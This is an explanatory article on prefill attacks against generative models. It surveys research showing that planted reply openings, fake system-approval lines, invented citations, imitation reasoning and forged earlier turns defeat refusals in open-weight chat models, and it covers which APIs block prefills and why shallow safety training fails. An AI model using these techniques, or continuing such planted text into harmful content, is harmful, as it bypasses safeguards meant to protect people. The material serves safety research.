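# When generative models continue planted partial outputs and when they override them

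## What it means for a model to continue or correct planted output

A generative model builds a text or an image in steps, and each step takes the output so far as input. Normally the model produced all of that output itself, but someone else can write or alter part of it, called planted content, and then let the model continue. The model defers to planted content if it continues in the direction that content sets, and overrides it if it returns to what it would have produced otherwise.

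Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, illustrate the difference with a request for advice on causing mass casualties with chemical weapons. When the request is sent normally, the model refuses and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention. The attacker then sends the same request but also writes the first dozen or so words of the reply, "Sure, here is how to" followed by the request's own words. The model continues from there and complies, listing factors to consider (the paper blacks out the particulars).

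A planted opening of this kind is called a prefill, which is text at the start of the reply that the model must continue. If the model had gone on to refuse after those words, that would have been a recovery, which is an override that begins when a harmful or mistaken partial output is already in place. Whether a model can recover, and in what form, depends on how it generates output.

### Three ways of generating

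Most chat models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | request, tokens so far). A separate program, the sampler, draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. With a prefill of k planted tokens, the sampler skips the first k draws and draws its first token from P(token k+1 | request, k planted tokens). At later steps, the planted tokens and the model's own both count as "tokens so far" in the same formula.

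A masked diffusion language model fills in a reply in any order. The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). In training, they masked a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all, and the network learned to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Generation starts from a fully masked reply. At each denoising step, the network predicts every masked position at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. If a reply has 100 positions and the sampler takes four equal steps, it keeps on average 25 of the 100 predictions in the first step, 25 of the 75 new predictions in the second, and so on until no masks remain. The sampler can choose which predictions to mask again at random, or it can choose those in which the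 network was least confident.

A diffusion model processes text in both directions, so someone can plant text in the middle or at the end of a reply as easily as at the start. Diffusion is still the less common way to generate text, but it is no longer limited to small experiments. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes an open-weight model, built from Google's Gemma 4, that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and generates roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one graphics processor.

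Image diffusion starts from random noise determined by a seed. At each denoising step, the network uses the text prompt to help estimate the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it. After dozens of steps, a clean image remains. Each step can adjust every part of the image, so no patch is finished before the others. People can plant content by choosing the seed, providing a half-finished image, or providing an image with a missing region for the model to fill (inpainting).

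### Chat templates and the assistant header

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template converts the list of messages into that sequence, adding control tokens that mark where each message begins or ends and who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs open models, compares two chat models built on the same base model. The template for Mistral-7B-Instruct marks the start and end of each user message, while the one for Zephyr-7B puts a role label before every message. A model performs much worse when it receives the wrong control tokens.

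The most important markers here are those just before the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) calls them the assistant header, defined as the sequence of tokens between the user's prompt and the assistant's response. In Llama 3.1, the header consists of a marker that ends the user's turn, the word "assistant" between two more markers, and a blank line. Hugging Face warns that if a developer leaves the header out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

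A developer makes a prefill by putting text directly after the assistant header and omitting the end-of-turn marker. A developer plants an earlier turn by writing a complete assistant message, closing it, and adding another user message. In both cases, the template labels the words as the assistant's and doesn't record who wrote them.

Models that reason before answering write their reasoning in a separate block. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the answer closes this block before generation starts, so the model cannot use it to reason about the request. Another setting plants text inside the reasoning block and leaves it open.

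### Unable to correct, or failing to correct

Planted content can survive for two reasons. A model is unable to correct a planted token if the sampler keeps that token regardless of the probabilities the network assigns. A model fails to correct the token if the sampler allows a correction but the network assigns it too little probability.

A chat model cannot delete planted text, because its sampler only adds tokens at the end. It can still follow that text with a sentence such as "Actually, I can't help with that" and change course for the rest of the reply. So a chat model that carries on with a harmful answer has failed to correct in the second sense. Zhang and colleagues offer fairly direct evidence for this reading. When they inserted the assistant header again partway through a harmful reply, well-aligned models usually refused, even though their weights were unchanged and ordinary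 decoding had not produced a refusal.

The case of masked diffusion is nearly the reverse. Under the standard sampler, a position that holds a token keeps it until the end. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, give the example of a model that could correctly begin a sentence with "They sell" or "She sells". It fills both positions at the same moment, without coordinating them, and gets "She sell". The error then stays, since the sampler gives the two tokens a probability of exactly one of remaining as they are. (LLaDA's developers do speak of "remasking", but they mean putting back predictions from the current step. Tokens that the sampler kept earlier do not reopen.)

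Wang and colleagues' remedy is a sampler, ReMDM, that returns a filled-in token to the mask with probability σ and otherwise keeps it. Setting σ to zero gives the standard sampler. A cap on σ at each step keeps the expected number of masked positions the same as in ordinary masked diffusion, which is partly why the method works on a model that has already been trained. The same network can therefore revise a token under ReMDM but not under the standard sampler.

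Other developers have since gone further:

- Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, introduced token editing, which replaces a suspect token directly with another.
- Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, objects that a replacement may itself be wrong and then distorts the context for every other prediction, and proposes resetting suspect tokens to the mask.
- *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) returns to direct replacement and adds training that is meant to make the network's confidence more reliable when it reads its own output.
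- *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) builds the ability to revise into the diffusion process itself, on the ground that remasking at run time relies on confidence estimates and teaches the network nothing about correction.

These samplers are meant to repair a model's own mistakes, not to defend against planted text. One version of ReMDM chooses which tokens to reopen based on the probability the network gave each token when it filled it in. A planted token has no such probability because the network never filled it in, so whoever writes the sampler must decide how to treat it. Reopening a token also doesn't guarantee a correction, because the network predicts it again from the surrounding text. If an attacker planted that text too, it favours the same answer as before.

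An operator can also prevent the supplied tokens from being changed. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies replies in which fixed phrases alternate with runs of masks, and the network fills only the masks. It could in principle fill a gap with a refusal, but the attacker sets the length of each gap and the text on either side, which leaves little room for a coherent one. The result therefore depends on both the sampler's constraint and the model's predictions, and a single success rate for the attack does not separate the two.

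Whether an image model can override planted content depends on how that content is supplied. Inpainting software usually holds the supplied pixels fixed, so the model generates only the missing region and cannot change the rest, even if it shows something the model would never generate. When the model instead starts from a picture with noise added, the remaining denoising steps can redraw any part of it, and more noise allows more change.

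Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) use both forms in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a study of concept erasure, which alters an image model so that it no longer generates a chosen subject or style. In one test, they ran the original model for 5 or 10 of its 50 denoising steps and gave the unfinished picture to the altered model to complete. The altered model had at least 40 steps in which to steer away from the erased subject, so if the subject still returned, the sampler had not forced it to.

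### Why continuing is usually right

Nearly everyone who supplies partial output wants the model to continue it. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to start a reply with the marker that opens a Python code block, so that the model writes only code. Alibaba Cloud has its Qwen coding model finish a function that the developer has half written. Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Partial Mode* covers a customer-service greeting that must open every reply, long answers that need to resume after hitting a length limit, and characters in role play. A prefill can also begin a piece of JSON, a data format that other programs read, for the model to complete.

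Diffusion models have similar uses. Wen and colleagues list regenerating a passage the user dislikes, filling the blanks in a fixed form, and filling a template with facts from a document. Someone who repairs a scratched photograph by inpainting wants the patch to match what surrounds it. In all these cases, a model that discarded the supplied material would fail at the task.

The goal is therefore selective override, in which the model continues harmless material and turns away from material that is harmful or mistaken. The model can't distinguish the two by how the material was planted. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists getting around unnecessary refusals among the past uses of prefill. A developer who did that was correcting over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with the same technique that the attacker uses in the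 chemical weapons example. The model has to judge each case by the request and by what the continuation would contain.

### Who can plant content

Anyone who runs a model with open weights can plant output, because they control the sampler and can set the first tokens to anything just by typing them. Struppek and colleagues point out that the user can also switch off any separate filter on inputs and outputs, which leaves the model's own training as the main safeguard. They found the technique effective against every major family of open-weight models they tested.

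Users of a hosted model can plant an opening, or prefill, only if the provider's interface (its API) accepts one. Moonshot AI accepts prefills for Kimi K3. DeepSeek offers them as a beta feature, and its *Chat Completions API* also lists a field for supplying the reasoning that precedes the answer. Anthropic once recommended the technique, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* told developers that a few prefilled sentences could vastly improve performance. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models now accept a prefill, and requests to later models return an error. Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses unnecessary; it does not mention attacks.

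Editing a stored conversation is another way to plant output, and it remains possible on many systems that reject prefills. Anthropic's interface keeps no memory between requests by default, so the developer sends the whole history each time. According to its documentation, earlier assistant messages in that history need not come from Claude. Anyone who can edit an application's stored chats can also alter these messages, with or without the user's knowledge.

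Several recent Claude models now reject a request if someone has changed the messages, tools or system prompt that came before a block of the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and on some other models only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. It is intended to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train rival models. Developers can still submit the edited conversation by having the affected reasoning blocks removed. Anthropic keeps that option because developers edit histories for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or inserting a reminder.

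Evaluators plant content to see what a model does with it, and they often need material that a well-behaved model would not write. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its replies, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave the models under test the first d tokens of each reply, varying this depth d to see how far into a harmful answer a model would still stop complying. The text was off-policy, meaning that the tested models had not generated it themselves in that setting. An attacker's prefill is usually off-policy too. But a model that goes wrong unprompted has to recover from its own words, and a test with off-policy text may not predict how well it does that.

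## How often planted openings defeat refusals in chat models

Developers train chat models to begin with a refusal when a request is harmful. In 2023, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues showed that an attacker could get past this training in early open-weight models by writing the first words of the reply (a prefill), which they called a priming attack. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues published the same year, instead searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a request so that the model is likely to start its reply with "Sure, here is". The search needs the model's weights and hours of computing, whereas an attacker using a prefill types the opening words directly.

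Later researchers had a second model write the openings, mixed harmless text with harmful text, or combined an opening with an optimised suffix. Struppek and colleagues point out that most of these studies covered only a few models and openings, so it was hard to tell how general the weakness was.

### A test of 50 open-weight models

A February 2026 study tested 50 models from six providers, including the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama and GPT-OSS families. The researchers sent each model the 179 requests in ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests that mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared 23 kinds of prefill, which they call strategies, with five variants of each. That makes 115 attempts per request and more than 20,000 replies per model.

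Nobody tuned these prefills by hand, and an attacker could make them all with free tools. The variants for 20 of the strategies came from a public copy of Gemma 3 27B that had been abliterated, meaning its weights were edited to remove refusals. A short script made the variants for the other three by scrambling existing prefills.

Two judge models scored the replies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much a reply would help with the harmful goal, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or harmless. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply scored at least 4 and was labelled harmful. Neither judge saw the planted opening, so an agreement written by the attacker could not by itself make a reply count as a success.

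Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model that nearly always refuses may still comply once in 115 tries. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent every request 115 times without a prefill. They split those replies into 23 groups of five and reported the best group, for comparison with the best of the 23 prefill strategies. The table gives the share of ClearHarm requests that succeeded for six large models.

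| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 | No prefill, any of 115 | Best single strategy (5 tries) | Any strategy (115 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | under 1% | under 1% | 32% | 75% |

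Kimi-K2-Thinking shows the effect most clearly. Without prefills, it refused more than nine in ten requests however often the researchers repeated them, but with prefills every request eventually succeeded. The effect extends beyond weapons questions. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests covering fraud, hate, disinformation and other harms, the any-strategy success rates for these six models ranged from 80% to 96%.

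Qwen3-Next Thinking probably resists planted openings better than the other models, but it is hard to say by how much because its low attack success rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. The best strategy succeeded on 88% of requests when GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone scored the replies and 97% when Qwen3Guard alone did, but only 32% when both judges had to accept the same reply. No other model in the table has a gap nearly as large. When both judges must accept the reply, Qwen3-Next Thinking also has the lowest rate if success with any strategy counts.

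Where the opening is planted also matters for models that reason before they answer. Struppek and colleagues usually planted it at the start of the reasoning. Harmful material then tended to appear in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the answer. They counted such replies as successes because, on reading them, they found that the harmful material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. GPT-OSS-120B resisted this fairly well (25% success with any strategy), so the figures in the table come from a different set-up, in which the attacker leaves the reasoning empty and plants the opening in the answer. Even without any prefill, leaving the reasoning empty raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 115 tries from under 1% to 30%.

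### Weak refusals and model size

For some models, the attacker hardly needs a prefill. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 93% of the requests at least once in 115 tries without a prefill. That left little room for an increase, and prefills raised the rate to 98%. Their effect is clearer over five tries, where they raised the rate from 67% to 93%. Llama 4 Maverick and most of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output also had high rates without a prefill, as did the Qwen3 base models, which have had no chat training.

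So a high success rate isn't enough to show that the planted text defeated a refusal. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which reuses the 23 strategies, deals with this by subtracting the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one. (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a training method, and uses the difference as its measure of attack strength.)

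Larger models were no safer against prefills. In the Llama 3 chat models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the any-strategy rate stayed between 97% and 98%. In one series, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, it rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that this series' mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, may contribute to the increase, but they did not test this.

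In their tables, the best-of-five rate for Llama 3.1 without a prefill fell from 67% at 8 billion parameters to 23% at 405 billion. With the best prefill strategy, the rates were 93% and 91%. The larger model was much better at refusing without a prefill, but the best prefill strategy removed almost all of that advantage.

### Which openings work

The familiar cheerful agreement turns out to be one of the weakest openings. Averaged over the six models in the table, a generic agreement that doesn't mention the topic succeeded on 20% of requests. An agreement that names what the user asked for reached 47%. The three best strategies were:

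- text that imitates an internal system message approving the request (74%)
- an invented scholarly citation on the topic (68%)
- a line that announces step-by-step instructions, as if the answer had already begun (67%)

Openings that garble the text, for instance by reversing the words or breaking them up with punctuation, worked poorly. The ranking of openings also varies by model. Switching to another language worked well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking but was not among the best strategies overall. A developer who tests a model with only one stock opening could easily wrongly conclude that it is safe.

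These 23 strategies are model-agnostic, meaning they don't depend on the habits of a particular model. Struppek and colleagues also tailored a few openings to individual models. GPT-OSS-120B usually starts its reasoning with a brief safety assessment, so they planted an imitation that declared the request acceptable. This succeeded on 92% of requests, compared with 17% for the best model-agnostic strategy planted in the same place. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, an imitation of the model's own reasoning about harm raised the success rate from 32% to 55%, and to 84% when the attacker also cut the reasoning short. The researchers did little prompt engineering to get these results.

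*J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes short, fixed openings like these from "deep" prefills, which contain several sentences or part of an answer. The rates above are for short, fixed openings, and Struppek and colleagues leave the effect of length to later work.

### Whether the answers are any good

An attack that makes a model comply is less worrying if it also makes the model less capable. To check for this, Struppek and colleagues tested similar planted openings on harmless problems from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

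GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96% of MATH-500, but with its reasoning left empty, almost every strategy lowered its score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The system-message imitation lowered it by 17 points and the invented citation by 38. On GPQA Diamond the average loss was 15 points. The two Qwen3-Next models, which still reasoned after the opening, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 except with the strategies that garble the text. The opening tailored to GPT-OSS, which leaves the model room to reason, lowered its score by only about 5 points on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA. The missing reasoning, rather than the planted words, therefore seems to explain most of the loss. The loss may not matter much to an attacker who wants facts that the model already knows.

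Anyone who can plant an opening in an open-weight model can also remove its refusals by abliteration, which changes the model's weights. Without a prefill, abliterated versions of GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 98%, 92% and 78% of the requests within five tries. Prefilling the unmodified models achieved similar rates when a request counted as answered if any prefill strategy worked. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of harmful answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answer better in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the abliterated answer better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen models.

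Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They expect that most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. But the study's requests were fairly general and needed little reasoning, so performance on a specialised technical request could be worse. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, and Moonshot AI has since moved from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for newer models without a new test.

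### Cheap openings against optimised suffixes

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested how much an attacker can gain from trivial changes to the standard opening. They used three small models, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the first 100 requests in AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests that comes with a matching "Sure, here is" opening for each. One variant added a colon and a line break to that opening, and another dropped the agreement and turned the rest into a bold title. They counted a request as a success if the original opening or either variant worked.

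Together, the three versions succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma, 90% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. The gain over the standard opening was largest on Qwen, where that opening alone succeeded on 61%. Nearly all of that gain came from the version with the colon and line break, which succeeded on 98% by itself. Using several versions helped on Llama, where the best single one succeeded on 77%, but made almost no difference on Gemma.

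Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen refused most often, but it was also the easiest to defeat with a prefill. A model's refusal rate on ordinary requests therefore appears to be a poor predictor of how often it refuses after a planted opening.

Gemma's rate was low because it often continued the opening briefly and then broke off to refuse, sometimes in the middle of an otherwise fluent answer. This shows that even a 7-billion-parameter model can recover from a planted opening. Qwen did so least often. The researchers have no firm explanation for the difference, but they note that none of the three models naturally begins a reply with "Sure", so the models may resist partly because the opening doesn't fit their usual style.

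Prefills succeeded more often than GCG, by up to 82 percentage points, but that margin may partly reflect a weak version of GCG. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used their own implementation, which stops early when the search stalls, and on Llama and Gemma it did about as well as no attack. Published success rates for GCG on one older model, Llama-2-7B, range from 24% to 88%, and they place their version at the low end of such results. The difference in computing time is more reliable, since the whole prefill experiment took about 7 hours on an A100 graphics processor, while GCG took about 64 hours for the same 100 requests.

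They also combined the two methods in the attack that gives the paper its title. The attacker puts the optimised string at the start of the assistant's reply instead of at the end of the user's message, and uses the same string for every request. The stronger version builds the string one token at a time. With Llama, it succeeded on 71 of 100 requests, up to 64 percentage points more than GCG strings placed in the user's message. With Gemma, it succeeded on 31%, more than any simple opening did.

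Part of this gain came from the new attack's target, a slightly different opening sentence, rather than from where the string was placed. When the researchers gave ordinary GCG the same target, it caught up or nearly caught up on Gemma and Llama. Placing the string in the reply kept a clear lead only on Qwen. On Llama and Qwen, the optimised strings still did worse than three openings that anyone could write in a minute. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis conclude that defenders should worry more about the easier attack, and should test against a range of openings instead of the standard one.

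### What hosted services block

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reject any conversation that ends with an assistant message, so the model never receives the prefill. Anthropic began rejecting prefills on its newer models with Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead, and it gives the same advice for Fable 5.2. It has also been retiring the oldest models that accept prefills.

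The rule applies outside Anthropic's own service as well. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a complaint on Google's developer forum from June 2026, a user posted the error that came back when a Google coding tool sent Opus 4.6 a conversation ending in an assistant message. (The error message states that the conversation must end with a user message.)

OpenAI has been more open about the safety reason. Someone replying on the company's behalf in a developer forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, called prefill "super nice for prompt engineering" but ruled it out because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". A reply in another thread, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, tells a developer that OpenAI will not continue an assistant message. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation,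 and neither post shows that the policy covers every service that sells access to OpenAI's models.

Besides DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Mistral accepts prefills, according to LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the manual for a library that connects programs to many providers. Whether a model accepts prefills can also depend on which company hosts it. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tried 11 models through several services and reports that Amazon's Bedrock rejected prefills for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, and Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o.

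Where a service accepted the prefill, between 0.5% and 15.7% of Do's attempts succeeded. These rates aren't directly comparable with the higher ones from Struppek and colleagues, who counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 5 or 115 attempts worked. Do counted single attempts and also pursued different goals, namely malicious code and the disclosure of hidden instructions. Other attacks on closed models have been much more successful. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who got past the refusals of the entire Claude family of the time by combining prefills with a random search for a suffix.

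Bedrock's block on prefills protects the service but doesn't change the model. Prefill attacks on Llama-3.1-8B never succeeded in Do's test because Bedrock rejected the requests, but they succeeded on 90% of requests when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the same model themselves. Anyone can download the model, and according to Do, the common programs for running open models (Ollama, vLLM and TGI) accept prefills unless an administrator adds a check.

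A rule about the last message also doesn't cover earlier ones, so an attacker can still plant an agreement in a previous turn. In Do's test, set-ups with invented earlier turns accounted for most of the successes, but these set-ups usually included a planted opening too. Anthropic checks for edited histories, which prevents some of these attacks but not all. Fable 5.1 also has separate safety classifiers that can decline harmful requests that do reach the model.

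## Why chat models continue a planted opening

A language model learns from text which words tend to follow others. The first words of a reply usually indicate what the rest will say. For example, a reply that begins "Sure, here is how to" nearly always goes on to give instructions. An attacker who plants those words exploits this pattern.

### The odds of compliance

Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request once in 10,000 tries. Suppose also that a particular opening has a probability of 0.5 in its compliant replies and 1 in 10 million in its refusals. (These numbers are only illustrative.) By Bayes' rule, the odds of compliance after the opening are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities:

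1/10,000 × (0.5 / 0.0000001) = 500

So the opening moves the odds of compliance from about 1 to 10,000 to 500 to 1.

More ordinary refusal training doesn't help much here. Even if the model complied only once in a million tries without a prefill, the same opening would still make the odds 5 to 1 in favour of compliance. This may partly explain why Qwen3-8B refused so reliably without an attack but was so easy to defeat with a prefill.

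It helps much more to teach the model that a reply can start with "Sure, here is how to" and still end in a refusal. If training raises the opening's probability within refusing replies to 1 in 1,000, the ratio falls from 5 million to 500. The odds of compliance are then 1 to 20, so the model complies about 5% of the time.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) formalizes a similar idea. It writes a model's output distribution as a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. Text that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ raises the weight of P₋. The paper proves that if the two parts differ enough, then for any α above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost entirely like P₋. The theorem is about prompts, but a planted opening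 should shift the weights in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave roughly like this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for instance, a psychopath would. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. Their formula adds the evidence from the examples to the model's prior log-odds, and its predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The probabilities followed an S-shaped curve, so a few more examples near the tipping point could change the model's behaviour abruptly.

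A smaller observation in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also supports this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read text in the voice of a noir detective or a pirate captain without being told about the role. It assigned the text low probability at first, but higher probability as it read on. The paper speculates that the model was updating its estimate of who was speaking. Neither experiment used a planted opening to a harmful reply, and a good fit to Bayes' rule doesn't show that the network performs that calculation internally.

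### Observing and intervening

The inference in the odds example is flawed because it treats the opening as evidence about the model's own reply. That is reasonable if the model wrote the opening, since the words are a good sign that this is one of its rare compliant replies. But an opening typed by an attacker shows what the attacker wants, and the model's own tendency to comply is still 1 in 10,000.

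*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses a closely related mistake, in which a model treats its own guess as if someone better informed had made it. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew.

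When the expert opens box 1, this model can correctly infer that the prize is there. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random because it has no information about where the prize is. It then draws the same inference from its own choice and predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the true chance is one half.

Observing an action differs from intervening. Observing the expert choose box a gives P(location | a), which puts the prize in box a with certainty. If the model chooses box a without knowing the location, the right quantity is P(location | do(a)), which equals P(location), the probability before the choice. The "do" marks an action that the hidden fact did not influence, so the action is not evidence about that fact.

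Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out most often. A model that treated its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. A model that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines early on and found the best one in all three runs.

They don't discuss prefill attacks, but the same correction applies to the odds example. A model that treated the opening as an intervention would drop the factor of 5 million, and the odds of compliance would stay at 1 to 10,000. It would still have to continue the planted words with a refusal, and ordinary training data contains very few refusals that start with an agreement.

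A chat model normally can't make this correction, because the tokens it receives look the same whoever wrote them. According to Ortega and colleagues, a token and its intervened version are best treated as two different symbols, and a model has to learn about each separately. They propose letting the model act first, then having an expert show what they would have done in the same situation. Records of experts at work are not enough in general, because they don't show what an expert would do after the model's own choices.

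Training a model on its own output removes part of the problem. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper, outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, and then conditions on that guess as if it were evidence. They prove, in a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates this kind of error.

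Reinforcement learning also trains chat models on their own replies, which should make the opening of a reply a better guide to how it continues. But this training doesn't teach a model to tell its own openings from planted ones, and it may even strengthen the inference from opening to continuation that prefilling relies on.

### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard diagnosis of why chat models continue a planted opening. It introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. The odds example treats the model as a forecaster and does not cover this effect of safety training.

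They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the corresponding base models, which have had no safety training. The test material was 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position in an answer, both models received the request and the answer so far, and the researchers compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

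KL = Σ P_chat(token) × log [P_chat(token) / P_base(token)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So a few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next word much as the base model did. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline on Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 later.

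KL divergence measures every difference between two models, including style. Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that the base model preferred more than the chat model did, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. A high divergence late in a reply would therefore not prove that a model can still refuse there. The measure also covers only the output, so it can't show whether the network still represents the text as harmful internally.

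Qi and colleagues' second finding helps explain why such a shallow change can look so effective. Without a planted opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85%. Planting the words "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced these rates to 2% and 1%, and the other refusal openings tested reduced them to between 3% and 16%.

Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the model start with a few refusal words. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to the harmful requests it was tested on.

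The same tendency leads to harmful answers when someone else supplies a harmful opening. Without an attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to almost no requests, but it gave them to 42% of requests after 5 planted tokens of a harmful answer and to 57% after 40. The 57% rate is not far below the base model's rate with no planted opening.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, and people don't naturally write the first half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for replies it generates itself. Once it reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

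The data that developers use to compare good and bad replies may add to this. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the signal that marks the preferred reply is often in its early tokens.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still starts from this diagnosis that the first tokens matter most, and trains a model to write an explicit safety decision there before it answers. When the researchers overwrote that decision, the answers became safer or less safe to match, so even a model with this training follows a decision that someone else wrote.

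### Why training changes later tokens so little

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a refusal, but it changes the model's predictions of the later tokens very little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because the base model can already predict those tokens.

They call a model's tendency to extend the current reply in the direction it has already taken autoregressive consistency. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every ε above zero, there is a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Once enough of the text is in place, the model predicts each following token with near certainty.

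Tokens that a model already predicts confidently have little effect on training. Each training step adjusts the model's weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the weights. The usual loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and its gradient with respect to that token's score is p − 1. A token with probability 0.01 therefore gives a gradient of size 0.99, while one with probability 0.99 gives only 0.01.

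Lyu and colleagues extend this to the model's weights. They show that when the actual next token has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores. If ε is tiny, the late part of a refusal contributes almost nothing to training, which mostly changes its opening words.

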